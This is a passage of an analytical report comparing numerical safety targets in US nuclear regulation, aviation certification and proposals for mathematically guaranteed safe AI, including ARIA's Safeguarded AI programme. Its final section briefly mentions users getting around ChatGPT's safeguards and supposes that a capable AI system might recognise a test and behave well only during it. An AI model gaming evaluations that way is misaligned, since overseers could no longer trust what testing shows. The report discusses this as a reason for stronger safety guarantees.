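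The NRC issued a corrected rule in 1988. Under it, the NRC does not consider costs when it defines or ensures adequate protection, or when it makes an owner comply with existing requirements. The rule survived a second challenge, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

The lower tier is stricter than the British duty, because an owner cannot refuse a measure necessary for adequate protection even if its cost is grossly disproportionate. Beyond that tier, the American rule is much more lenient. The NRC must show that a backfit would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost. In Britain, the operator has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

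The safety goals help define "substantial". Before staff compare costs and benefits, they usually estimate how much the proposed requirement would reduce core damage frequency. Under guidelines from 1995, a reduction of 10⁻⁴ per year or more is clearly substantial. A plant already below 10⁻⁴ cannot achieve a reduction that large, even if the backfit prevents every accident. A smaller reduction may still qualify, and staff examine a proposal more closely if the containment has more than a 1 in 10 chance of failing early after core damage. But the NRC has more difficulty requiring further improvements at plants with lower estimated risk.

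This test can screen out measures that are worth their cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a $20,000 valve would reduce a reactor's core damage frequency by 10⁻⁷ per year, each accident would cost $10 billion, and the plant has 30 years left. The expected saving would be 10⁻⁷ × $10 billion × 30 = $30,000. But the reduction is only a thousandth of what the NRC calls clearly substantial, so its staff would probably never compare the saving with the price, whereas a British operator would have to install the valve.

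### The case for stopping

A regulator who requires every improvement that looks sensible on its own, as the valve does, may order hundreds of them over a plant's life. Workers must install and test the new equipment, and operators must understand how it behaves in an emergency. Under the 1985 backfit rule, staff therefore had to consider whether a change would make the plant more complicated and so less safe. They also had to consider how much work it would create for the NRC, whose engineers, like ONR's inspectors, have limited time.

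A second argument is that the money could do more good elsewhere. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed that a safety measure at a reactor should prevent about as much harm per dollar as other ways to protect the public. It suggested a limit of $100 per person-rem, a unit that adds up the radiation doses of everyone exposed, or about $1 million per life saved. The limit then common in radiation protection was ten times as high. The NRC's advisers also worried that spending too much on safety could damage a country's economy and so create other dangers, though they thought Americans might be willing to pay more for reactor safety than for many other things.

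This argument would be stronger if someone spent the savings on safety elsewhere. A utility that avoids a $10 million backfit will not spend the $10 million on road safety. Its customers may benefit from lower electricity bills, but that is not the saving of lives implied by the comparison.

A fixed goal may also encourage designers to do better than it. By 1990, an industry research institute and General Electric had adopted a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ as a target for new reactors, ten times stricter than the NRC's guideline. The Commission applauded both but refused to make the target a requirement. If it had turned every voluntary improvement into a rule, companies would have had a reason to stop making them. British companies face a similar disincentive, because inspectors can come to enforce an industry's good practice as the standard.

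The industry called its stricter target a goal for protecting the owner's investment. Chauncey Starr, of the Electric Power Research Institute, had argued in 1981 that protecting an expensive plant often required more safety than protecting the public did. If so, owners who protected their plants would often meet the public safety goal anyway. But an owner has little financial reason to pay for a containment or a remote site, which protect the neighbours but not the plant, so Starr wanted the NRC to set standards for those.

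The case for stopping also assumes that the goal covers everything that matters, but the American health objectives cover only deaths. A plant can meet them even if its neighbours have good reason to fear losing their homes, because a release after a successful evacuation may kill few people and still leave a town uninhabitable. In 1997 NRC staff cited Chernobyl when they noted that no goal covered contaminated land, but in 2000 they advised against a numerical goal for it because the consequences were too hard to predict. They raised the matter again after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and in 2013 the Commission decided to update its guidance on cost-benefit analysis instead.

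### Accepting a little more risk

The backfit rule limits what the NRC can add to a plant. For owners who want to remove or relax requirements, the guidance is the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174. It first appeared in 1998, and the 2018 revision was still the latest on the NRC's list of guides in April 2026.

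An owner who wants to change the terms of its licence calculates the plant's present risk and how much the change would increase it. The guide sorts requests into three regions.

| Increase in CDF per reactor-year | Increase in LERF per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it, normally without a calculation of total risk |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
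| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider it |

The owner must satisfy both sets of figures. The NRC may resist even a very small increase in risk if there are signs that the plant's total risk is well above the guidelines, because it then wants the owner to look for ways to reduce that total. The boundaries are deliberately blurry, and reviewers examine a request more closely as its results approach a boundary.

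The numbers are only one of five conditions. The change must comply with existing regulations unless the owner asks for an exemption, and it must leave sufficient safety margins, meaning the gap between the stresses that equipment is expected to face and those it can withstand. The owner must monitor the change's effects afterwards.

The remaining condition is defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails. The guide lists four: a robust plant, safeguards that prevent core damage, a containment, and measures such as evacuation that protect people after a release. The owner should keep a reasonable balance among them, and so can't let the containment decay because the calculated chance of core damage is tiny. Backup systems should remain independent and different enough that one fault is unlikely to disable them all. The owner also shouldn't rely too heavily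 on inspections and operator actions to make up for weaker hardware.

Defence in depth is partly a safeguard against errors in the risk calculation. A PRA includes only the failures its analysts have thought of and know how to model. According to the 2018 guide, nobody could yet calculate how an organisation's performance affects a plant's risk. A second cooling system might help in an accident that nobody foresaw, but a PRA does not count that benefit.

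### Using part of the permitted increase

Suppose the owner of the plant with two diesel generators wants to overhaul them while the reactor is running, to avoid an expensive shutdown. One generator would then be out of service more often, and the chance that both fail during a blackout would rise from 0.002 to 0.0026. The frequency of core damage from this sequence would become 0.05 × 0.0026 × 0.1 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, an increase of 3 × 10⁻⁶.

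If the plant's total core damage frequency was 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, it rises to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, still less than half the guideline. The containment fails early in 5% of these accidents, which adds 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ large early releases per year. If their total frequency was 2 × 10⁻⁶, it also stays well below its guideline. Both increases fall in the middle region, so the NRC will consider the request.

The owner must still satisfy the other conditions. It might bring in a portable generator during each overhaul, but it would have to show that it was not relying too much on workers to connect it in time. It would also have to explain the benefit of the change and why it is worth the extra risk. Afterwards it would record how often the diesels fail or are out of service, in case 0.0026 was too optimistic.

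This change uses up a twentieth of the gap between the plant's original core damage frequency and the guideline. Another 18 changes of the same size would raise the frequency to 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, just under 10⁻⁴. Each would look small, but together they would more than double the risk of core damage. An owner could also split a change worth 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which the NRC would not normally consider, into four requests of 3 × 10⁻⁶ each.

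For this reason the guide calls for tracking the cumulative effect of changes. The owner's PRA should include the changes already made, and a request that approaches the guidelines should describe the combined effect of those changes and the trend in the plant's risk. An owner may combine several changes in one request, so that improvements offset increases. But the owner should not make a fairly likely accident more likely to improve protection against an unlikely one, such as an earthquake.

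### Whether the goal has become an allowance

The owner in this example benefits from having a plant that is safer than the goal, because it can ask to make changes that leave the plant less safe. It has less freedom than a pure allowance would give it, since each change must be small and needs permission.

The NRC answers this objection in the guide. It says it could in theory have let owners remove any measure that was not needed for adequate protection and either did little to reduce risk or cost more than its benefits justified. It chose a stricter policy that allows only small increases in risk and requires enough defence in depth and margin, because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging. It says reactors should routinely operate at "a prudent margin above adequate protection", and gives the numerical guidelines as an example of such a margin. On this view,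 a plant that moves from 4 × 10⁻⁵ towards 10⁻⁴ is reducing its safety margin without approaching the point at which the public lacks adequate protection.

This is a good answer to the worry that the estimates may be wrong, but a less convincing one to the worry that owners will give up cheap safety measures. The guide includes a weak version of the British question. An owner whose results approach the guidelines should discuss whether it could make the change with a smaller increase in risk, but an owner far below them may never have to. For existing plants, the goal seems to be a stopping rule for the NRC and a conditional allowance for the owner.

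In 1990 the NRC said that its safety goals were for judging regulations in general, not for specific licensing decisions, and that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Guide 1.174, however, applies figures derived from those goals to individual plants. The figures are only guidelines, but an owner planning a change now knows roughly how much extra risk the NRC will consider.

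### Goals that applicants propose for themselves

For new reactors, the Commission had begun to treat the goals more like limits. In 2020 it said that its safety goal policy provided "an acceptable minimum safety standard for new reactors". That year the NRC also endorsed, with clarifications, an industry method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. Under this method, a design's average risks "shall not exceed" 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for early death and 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year for fatal cancer.

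The NRC's new licensing rule, Part 53, gives designers more choice. It took effect on 29 April 2026 as an optional route, according to a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Applicants can still use the older routes, Parts 50 and 52 (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

Under Part 53, applicants propose their own measures of risk and the levels their reactors should meet, then show that the design protects the public. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that PRA mostly supplements fixed requirements under the older rules, but is central under Part 53 to deciding which equipment matters for safety and how to plan for emergencies. The NRC says the levels are not a "real-time requirement", which suggests that an operator would not break the rule merely because its plant's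 calculated risk temporarily exceeded a level.

Letting applicants choose the measure is practical, because core damage frequency was devised for reactors with solid fuel that can melt and makes little sense for a design whose fuel is already liquid. Letting them choose the level is more troubling, because a designer could propose a goal it knows its reactor already meets, which would not require any improvement to the design. How much this matters will depend on what the NRC accepts. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, the new framework draws on the project that produced the industry method of 2020, so some applicants may propose the two familiar health objectives.

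The NRC changed a proposal on health objectives before it finished the Part 53 rule, and expanded the language on alternative ways to assess risk, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. Some commenters had found earlier drafts too rigid. Alongside Part 53, the NRC proposed letting applicants rely in some cases on design approvals and tests from other federal departments. That proposal concerns the evidence for a reactor's safety more than the required level of safety. The NRC's separate proposal to drop ALARA concerns radiation exposure, not the safety goals.

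## Aviation failure targets and the rules that stand beside them

Aircraft makers have a numerical target for catastrophic failures, but they must also follow design rules that apply whatever the calculated probability. A maker cannot leave out a backup by showing that the main part hardly ever fails. The best argument for this approach is that engineers can check a design more reliably than they can estimate a very small probability. They can see from a drawing whether a rudder has one hydraulic supply or two, but they cannot watch the rudder for a billion hours to measure how often it fails.

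In the United States, the main requirement is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness standards for large aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised it in August 2024 through *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect that September. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. The FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), interprets "extremely improbable" as a chance on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The circular is guidance, so manufacturers may show compliance in other ways.

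### Sharing out one accident in ten million hours

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British aviation officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that roughly a tenth of those accidents came from hazards in the aircraft's systems, such as its controls and hydraulics, so they concluded that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷).

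That target covered all the systems together, so nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it without analysing every hazard and adding up the results. The officials found this impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. Sassofia (2024), a training company, calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. It has kept the numbers because aircraft built to them, and to the design rules, have been acceptably safe in service.

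If one catastrophic failure condition occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the expected number of such failures among the thousand aircraft in the earlier example is only 0.09 in thirty years. If each aircraft has 100 such conditions, all at that rate, the expected number of catastrophic accidents is nine. The FAA also accepts that a calculated value up to three times the target may count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, which could raise the total to 27. The FAA says its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

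Makers must show that each catastrophic failure condition meets the target, but the rule doesn't limit the combined probability of all of them. An aircraft with 200 such conditions is therefore allowed twice the total probability that the British officials had in mind. A maker might also be tempted to divide one broad failure condition into several narrow ones, each with its own 10⁻⁹ target.

Whether a system's failure probability comes close to the permitted maximum depends partly on which features the designer can adjust. Backups, for example, can only be added in whole units. A control channel that fails once in 100,000 hours is far too unreliable on its own, but the chance that two independent channels both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, ten times lower than the target of 10⁻⁹.

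Inspection intervals, however, can be almost any length. Suppose a main pump fails once in a million hours, and its backup fails at the same rate but nobody notices until it is tested. If mechanics test the backup every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has failed by the end of an interval is 1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻³. The chance of losing both pumps is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is exactly the target. Inspections cost airlines money, so a maker has a reason to choose the longest interval that still passes. If a maker began with cautious assumptions about a new system, the FAA allows it to use data from service to extend the intervals later.

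### Matching the target to the harm

Less serious failures have looser targets. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) already called for more severe failures to be less probable. The 2024 scale has four levels of severity above failures with no effect on safety.

| Failure condition | Typical effects | Permitted probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ or less |
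| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less |

The scale stops at two deaths, so a failure that would kill two people has the same target as one that would kill 300.

The FAA also applies the target to each flight, rather than each hour, when a failure matters only in one phase of flight. A maker therefore cannot meet the target by averaging such a risk over a long flight. Suppose a fault can cause a crash only during landing, with a chance of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, and the aircraft usually flies for ten hours. The average risk of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour would meet the target, but the aircraft fails because its risk per flight is 5 × 10⁻⁹.

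Unlike a British employer, a manufacturer has no general duty to reduce a failure's risk further once its calculated probability is below 10⁻⁹. But the FAA says that meeting the number provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculation that puts it below 10⁻⁹ is not enough to show compliance.

### No single failure, however unlikely

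Under the strictest rule, a designer must assume that any one component or connection will fail during a flight, however unlikely that failure is, and must show that the result would not be catastrophic.

Suppose a manufacturer could make a control rod that breaks only once in a trillion hours (an invented figure). That is a thousand times better than the target, so a firm minimising cost would fit only one. But if a broken rod would crash the aircraft, the single-failure rule normally requires a second path for the pilot's commands, or some other way to survive the break. This rule is easy to write as a logical formula because it contains no probability, as the report later shows.

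The rule protects against errors in the estimate. The figure of one in a trillion might come from tests on good rods and not account for a batch of bad steel or a mechanic who leaves out a bolt. If the true rate is one in a million, a fleet that relies on single rods will lose aircraft. In a fleet with two independent paths, rods will still break, but the aircraft will land safely and the maker will have a chance to discover its mistake.

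A second rod is useful only if the same event doesn't break both. The FAA therefore defines a single failure to include any set of failures that the maker cannot show to be independent. Makers look for shared causes in three ways:

- They examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours.
- They work through outside events such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or a fire.
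- They look for errors in design, manufacture or maintenance that could disable several channels at once.

If two hydraulic pipes run side by side past a wheel, a burst tyre could cut both. Multiplying their separate failure rates would therefore make losing both look less likely than it is. The FAA treats the two breaks as one failure, and the manufacturer has to move a pipe or protect it.

One exception allows a maker to disregard a failure that any knowledgeable, experienced person would say simply could not happen, but the maker cannot use a probability to argue this. Another covers engine discs that burst, which have separate rules because no aircraft can carry a spare for every spinning disc. The FAA also requires particular features or reliability tests for escape slides and emergency lighting, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate their probability.

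The most serious objection is that a second part adds weight, cost and new ways to fail, and may add almost no safety if the first part is that reliable. The FAA accepted a version of this argument for thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground by directing engine thrust forward. Manufacturers previously had to show that the aircraft stayed controllable if a reverser opened in flight. Under the 2024 rule, they may instead show that such an opening is extremely improbable, a basis on which the FAA had already approved many designs. A consultancy objected, citing three recent incidents, but the FAA replied that these were false indications or component failures in which no reverser had opened.

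So a probability can sometimes partly replace a design rule. A maker that takes this route must assume that an open reverser would crash the aircraft. The single-failure rule then applies, which means that no single failure may open the reverser.

### Hidden failures

A backup gives no protection once it has failed, and the crew may not know that it has. The FAA calls a failure latent if nothing detects or announces it when it happens. Before the 2024 revision, its rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure followed by just one more failure could cause a crash. According to the FAA, weak standards for latent failures had contributed to some accidents and incidents.

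The 10⁻⁹ target cannot close this gap alone, because it limits only the product of two probabilities. If a main pump failed once in 100 million hours, the target would be met even if its backup were out of order a tenth of the time, since 10⁻⁸ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹. Everyone aboard would then often depend on one pump and on the accuracy of its estimated failure rate.

For a catastrophe that needs only two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight, the maker must now also show three things. The first is that adding more fault tolerance is impractical. The second is that once one part has failed unnoticed, the chance of the catastrophe is still "remote", or on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. The third is that the hidden failures that could combine with each visible failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

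These conditions apply in addition to the overall target. If the backup is dead one time in 1,000, the main pump may fail no more than once in a million hours. If the main pump fails once in 100,000 hours, the backup may be dead no more than one time in 10,000. The maker can trade one probability against the other within limits.

A broader duty requires makers to eliminate, "as far as practical", every hidden failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, or else minimise the time it can stay hidden. The FAA expects makers to start with state-of-the-art monitors that warn the crew. If a monitor isn't practical, the next choice is an automatic check when the aircraft powers up or a check that the pilot starts. Inspections at long intervals are the last choice.

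This is the part of aviation law closest to the British ALARP duty. A maker cannot refuse a request for a practical monitor on the grounds that its design already achieves 10⁻⁹. But the FAA gives no disproportion factor, and "practical" probably leaves more room for argument about cost than "grossly disproportionate". The FAA also considers whether the remedy would create new risks. For example, if frequent checks meant taking apart complicated equipment beside the runway, mechanics might make more mistakes, and the work might be safer if done less often in a workshop.

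The duty does not apply if the system would meet its targets for hazardous and catastrophic failures even with the hidden failure already present. The FAA added this exclusion at the request of Garmin, an avionics maker. If a system has three backups so reliable that losing one unnoticed hardly matters, for example, the maker need not spend money on detecting the loss. The exclusion rewards robust designs, but it also lets a maker omit a monitor even when one would be cheap.

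### The European text

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted its rules on hidden failures in January 2020. Its counterpart to section 25.1309, which is in the same code as *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, also bans catastrophic single failures, requires hidden failures to be eliminated as far as practical, and sets the same limit of 1 in 1,000.

The remaining differences between the EASA and FAA rules are small. Where a hidden failure leaves the aircraft one failure from catastrophe, EASA asks the maker to show that more "redundancy" is impractical. The FAA wrote "fault tolerance" instead, because "redundancy" might be read as requiring a duplicate part when a monitor would do. EASA's text also lacks the exclusion that Garmin requested, so its duty to remove hidden failures applies more widely on paper. The FAA does not expect this to matter much in practice, since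 a maker that relies on the exclusion must assume the worst about the hidden failure.

EASA and the FAA also treat jammed flight controls differently. EASA exempts them only from the single-failure rule, while the FAA exempts them from all the requirements in paragraph (b), including the numerical ones. The FAA decided that calculating the probability of a jam was impractical. Under a separate rule, the maker must show that the aircraft can land safely with its controls jammed in any position they normally reach.

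### Software without a failure rate

Because pumps wear out, engineers can estimate how often pumps of a given type fail. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in a program will recur every time the triggering circumstances arise, on every aircraft that runs the program. The FAA distinguishes such errors from failures, and recognises that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible.

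Makers instead use development assurance, a set of procedures for finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and code. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous the procedures must be. The usual industry standard for software is DO-178C (2011), published by the standards body RTCA. Its five levels range from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, to E, for software with no effect on safety.

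At Level A, engineers trace the code back to written requirements, and many of the checks must be done by someone who did not do the original work. Engineers also measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. Suppose a program opens a thrust reverser only if the aircraft is on the ground and the throttle is at idle. The tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which testing only with both true and both false would not do. So in addition to a test with both conditions true, they need one with the aircraft airborne and the throttle at idle, and another with the aircraft on the ground and the throttle forward.

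Completing this work does not establish a failure rate for the program, and DO-178C says that a software level doesn't imply one. Analysts can put the pump's failure rate into their calculation, but they have no comparable number for the code that controls the pump. A calculated result of 10⁻⁹ therefore depends on the assumption that careful development has removed the dangerous mistakes.

Critics can fairly reply that a record of careful work does not measure safety. A team could follow every procedure and still implement a requirement that was wrong from the start. The FAA expects makers to confirm that requirements are complete and correct, but confirming this takes judgement. The defence of development assurance is that an invented failure rate would hide the same uncertainty by looking more precise.

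### Why testing cannot confirm the number

Suppose a system has a constant failure rate λ. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is no more than 10⁻⁹, engineers need a failure-free test so long that a worse system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = 3.0 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁹ hours.

One unit would have to run for about 340,000 years. A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years. A single failure would make the test longer, and any significant change to the system might mean starting again.

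In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argue that redundancy would not much shorten the testing needed. If two separately written programs each failed once in 100,000 hours, and their failures were independent, a maker could test each for a feasible time and multiply the results. But programmers may make the same mistakes, as the experiments that HSE cited suggest. Showing that the two programs almost never fail together would take about as long as testing a single program to the same target.

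Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that if someone starts with almost no information about a system and sees it run for t hours without a failure, they should expect about an even chance of a failure in the next t hours. A year without a failure therefore supports about even odds of another. Anyone who claims much more must already have had strong reasons to trust the system, and those reasons are just as hard to test.

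Neither paper shows that any aircraft is unsafe. The true failure rate may well be 10⁻⁹ or lower, even though nobody could have demonstrated this before the first flight.

### How airliners became so safe anyway

Airliners crash very rarely, which seems strange if nobody can verify the calculations behind them. The sociologist John Downer's explanation in *Rational Accidents* (2024) is that manufacturers mostly change their designs slowly. A new airliner closely resembles earlier ones that have flown for many millions of hours and whose accidents investigators have studied in detail. Engineers trust the new aircraft largely because they know what went wrong with earlier ones.

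The FAA's guidance fits this account, since under it a manufacturer with a simple, conventional system may be able to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable from engineering judgement and the service record of similar systems, without any calculation. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, had also asked the FAA to make sure that manufacturers justify their assumptions about new technology.

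If Downer is right, the failure target contributed less to aviation's safety record than its prominence suggests. Copying the target into an industry that builds few units, changes its designs quickly or has little experience of failure would also be a mistake. Many of the lessons behind aviation's record came from fatal crashes.

The numerical target is still useful because calculating the failure rate can show that a design with a backup is inadequate, even when the last few decimal places of the result are guesswork. The single-failure rule alone would allow a system with two unreliable channels, because no one failure would be catastrophic. If each channel failed once in 1,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour once in a million hours, a thousand times more often than the target allows.

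### The Boeing 737 MAX

Every rule described so far depends on somebody first deciding how bad a failure would be. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it could push the nose down again after the pilots raised it.

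Boeing had classified an unintended movement by MCAS in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic. The target for a major failure is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, ten thousand times looser than the target for a catastrophic one. The classification also meant that the single-failure rule did not apply, even though one bad sensor could crash the aircraft. According to the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on the first crash (KNKT, 2019), it also meant that Boeing did not have to analyse the failure with its more rigorous methods.

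The classification rested on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and counteract it. The NTSB (2019) found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but without reproducing the sensor fault that could set off MCAS. The test pilots therefore did not face the fault's other effects that the crews of the two crashed aircraft faced, including a shaking control column and warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

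Boeing had some evidence against its assumption. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and found the result catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). During development, Boeing also increased the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of international regulators that the FAA convened, found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

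These findings weaken the case for relying on design rules. Even if no probability estimate can override a rule, the rule is little help when an optimistic judgement about severity can prevent it from applying. A manufacturer has a financial reason to make that judgement, since a lower severity classification can remove the need for a sensor, months of analysis and perhaps extra pilot training.

The FAA's 2024 circular partly addresses this problem and implements an instruction from Congress on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. A maker that relies on the crew must check that pilots will recognise the warning and have time to act. It should also consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the chance of crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the maker may assume that the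 crew will respond correctly.

A practical safeguard against this weakness would be to have someone other than the maker challenge the severity classification, especially when it depends on a quick human response. A regulator could instead remove the weakness by making designers assume that the crew never helps, but that would be less practical. Almost any serious fault would then count as catastrophic, even though pilots recover from many failures, and makers would have to add equipment that might bring its own faults.

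### Components that learn from data

Machine learning makes development assurance harder. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a line of code to the requirement it implements. A neural network that recognises runways contains millions of numbers set by training, and no single number corresponds to a requirement such as "find the runway in rain". The requirements are also incomplete, because nobody can fully describe what a runway looks like.

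EASA applies similar discipline to the data and the training. Under its concept paper on machine learning (issue 2, March 2024), the developer defines the conditions in which the component will operate, then shows that the training and test data represent them. The developer must also estimate how well the component will perform on new data and check that it remains stable under small disturbances. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for formal specifications on trustworthy AI, and consulted on it into early 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later.

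Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for the same purpose. The first version focuses on models that engineers train in advance and then freeze. A model that kept learning in service could change after its approval and no longer match the one that engineers tested.

Even so, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ is too low to measure. Suppose a runway detector makes no dangerous error in a million test landings, each a fair and independent sample of real conditions. By the same arithmetic as before, its developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 in a million landings. If an error would be catastrophic, that upper bound is still about 3,000 times the target.

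A second copy of the network would not help, because it would misread the same image the same way, and the FAA would count the two errors as one failure. Two different networks trained on the same photographs might also make the same mistakes. The maker would need a different kind of check, such as radio guidance that does not use the camera, and would have to show that it works in the fog or glare that causes the network to fail.

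## Bounds on the probability of harm in AI safety proposals

Aircraft makers need design rules as well as a failure target, partly because nobody can test a system for a billion hours. Some AI researchers hope to rely more on a numerical target, often a probability bound, by proving mathematically that a system meets it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that AI systems that could do as much damage as aircraft or nuclear plants should meet standards at least as strict. David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse led the drafting of that proposal, and Dalrymple also led a British research programme with the same aim.

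### The case for a bound

Developers now judge a model's safety mostly by testing it, which includes asking people to try to make it misbehave, but these tests can miss faults. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasted. "When stakes are high, promising test results aren't enough," Dalrymple says on ARIA's page for the programme. Proponents compare AI to bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade. Engineers later understood the theory better and brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

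A bound also makes the standard public. A developer who claims that the chance of harm is below one in a million must write down what counts as harm and how the system is supposed to affect the world. Anyone, including regulators, can then dispute those assumptions. They can't do that if the company trains and evaluates its model by secret methods.

Proponents also expect the guarantee to be easy to check. A proof may be very hard to find, but a few hundred lines of code that people wrote and understand can be enough to check it. A regulator would have to trust that code and the assumptions, but not the company or the AI system that found the proof. Rival governments could check each other's systems in the same way, much as they verify compliance with nuclear treaties. Once somebody has written a good specification, checking the next system against it should take little effort, which gives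 companies less reason to skip the check.

Perhaps the most attractive feature of a numerical bound is that engineers work out the risk and the public decides how much risk to accept. A parliament can debate whether one in a million is low enough, but it can't usefully debate the inner workings of a neural network. Under ALARP, by contrast, somebody has to decide for every safeguard whether its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and two competent inspectors may disagree. With a numerical bound, they can't disagree about whether a calculated risk falls below it.

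Society might want a curve rather than a single number, with a lower permitted frequency for larger accidents, and somebody must still define harm. But a short list of public numbers would be easier to argue about than thousands of private engineering decisions.

### Who sets the number, and what a developer owes below it

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives no figure for acceptable risk. It proposes that the specification should encode "societal risk criteria", ideally chosen by collective deliberation, and that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to show that they meet these criteria.

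Developers don't have to reduce the risk any further once it is below the bound. One of the proposal's examples is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them, checking whether the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. Suppose two sequences would work equally well as a medicine, but one is a hundred times less likely to help somebody make a weapon. If both are below the bound, the laboratory may make either.

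The proposal excludes specifications that no system could ever completely satisfy, "to relieve optimisation pressure". An AI system told to make harm as unlikely as possible would never finish, because it could always do a little more. Given that instruction, a program controlling the gas heater from the earlier example might cut off the gas to the whole street. If the program only has to keep the probability of harm below a bound, it can meet that requirement and still heat the water.

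British regulators have had little need to worry about this, since employers rarely pursue safety without regard to cost. The argument is good against an unlimited duty to reduce risk but weaker against ALARP, which also lets the designer stop, at a point that depends on the cost of the next safeguard.

Safeguarded AI is a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. When ARIA announced its plans in April 2024, it compared its intended guarantees to the safety standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). It planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI agents and reduce their risks. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes agents that operate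 only within "agreed-upon guardrails" for one application, such as balancing an electricity grid. In the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA also hoped that success would help to reduce the danger from "rogue AIs" to an acceptable level.

In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann pays more attention to who should agree on the acceptable level of risk, and treats it as a choice that the people affected should help to make. The programme's interests include ways for them to deliberate about that level and mathematical bargaining methods for combining their preferences when they disagree. The thesis does not propose a numerical limit on risk or a duty to reduce risk below such a limit.

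ARIA has also become less ambitious about where such bounds would apply. In 2024 it wanted to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. By 2026 it thought timely international agreement on this was less likely, and it had moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The first applications are in cybersecurity. A company might use these tools because a customer or regulator wants a guarantee, but ARIA no longer expects such guarantees to become a general condition for releasing powerful AI any time soon.

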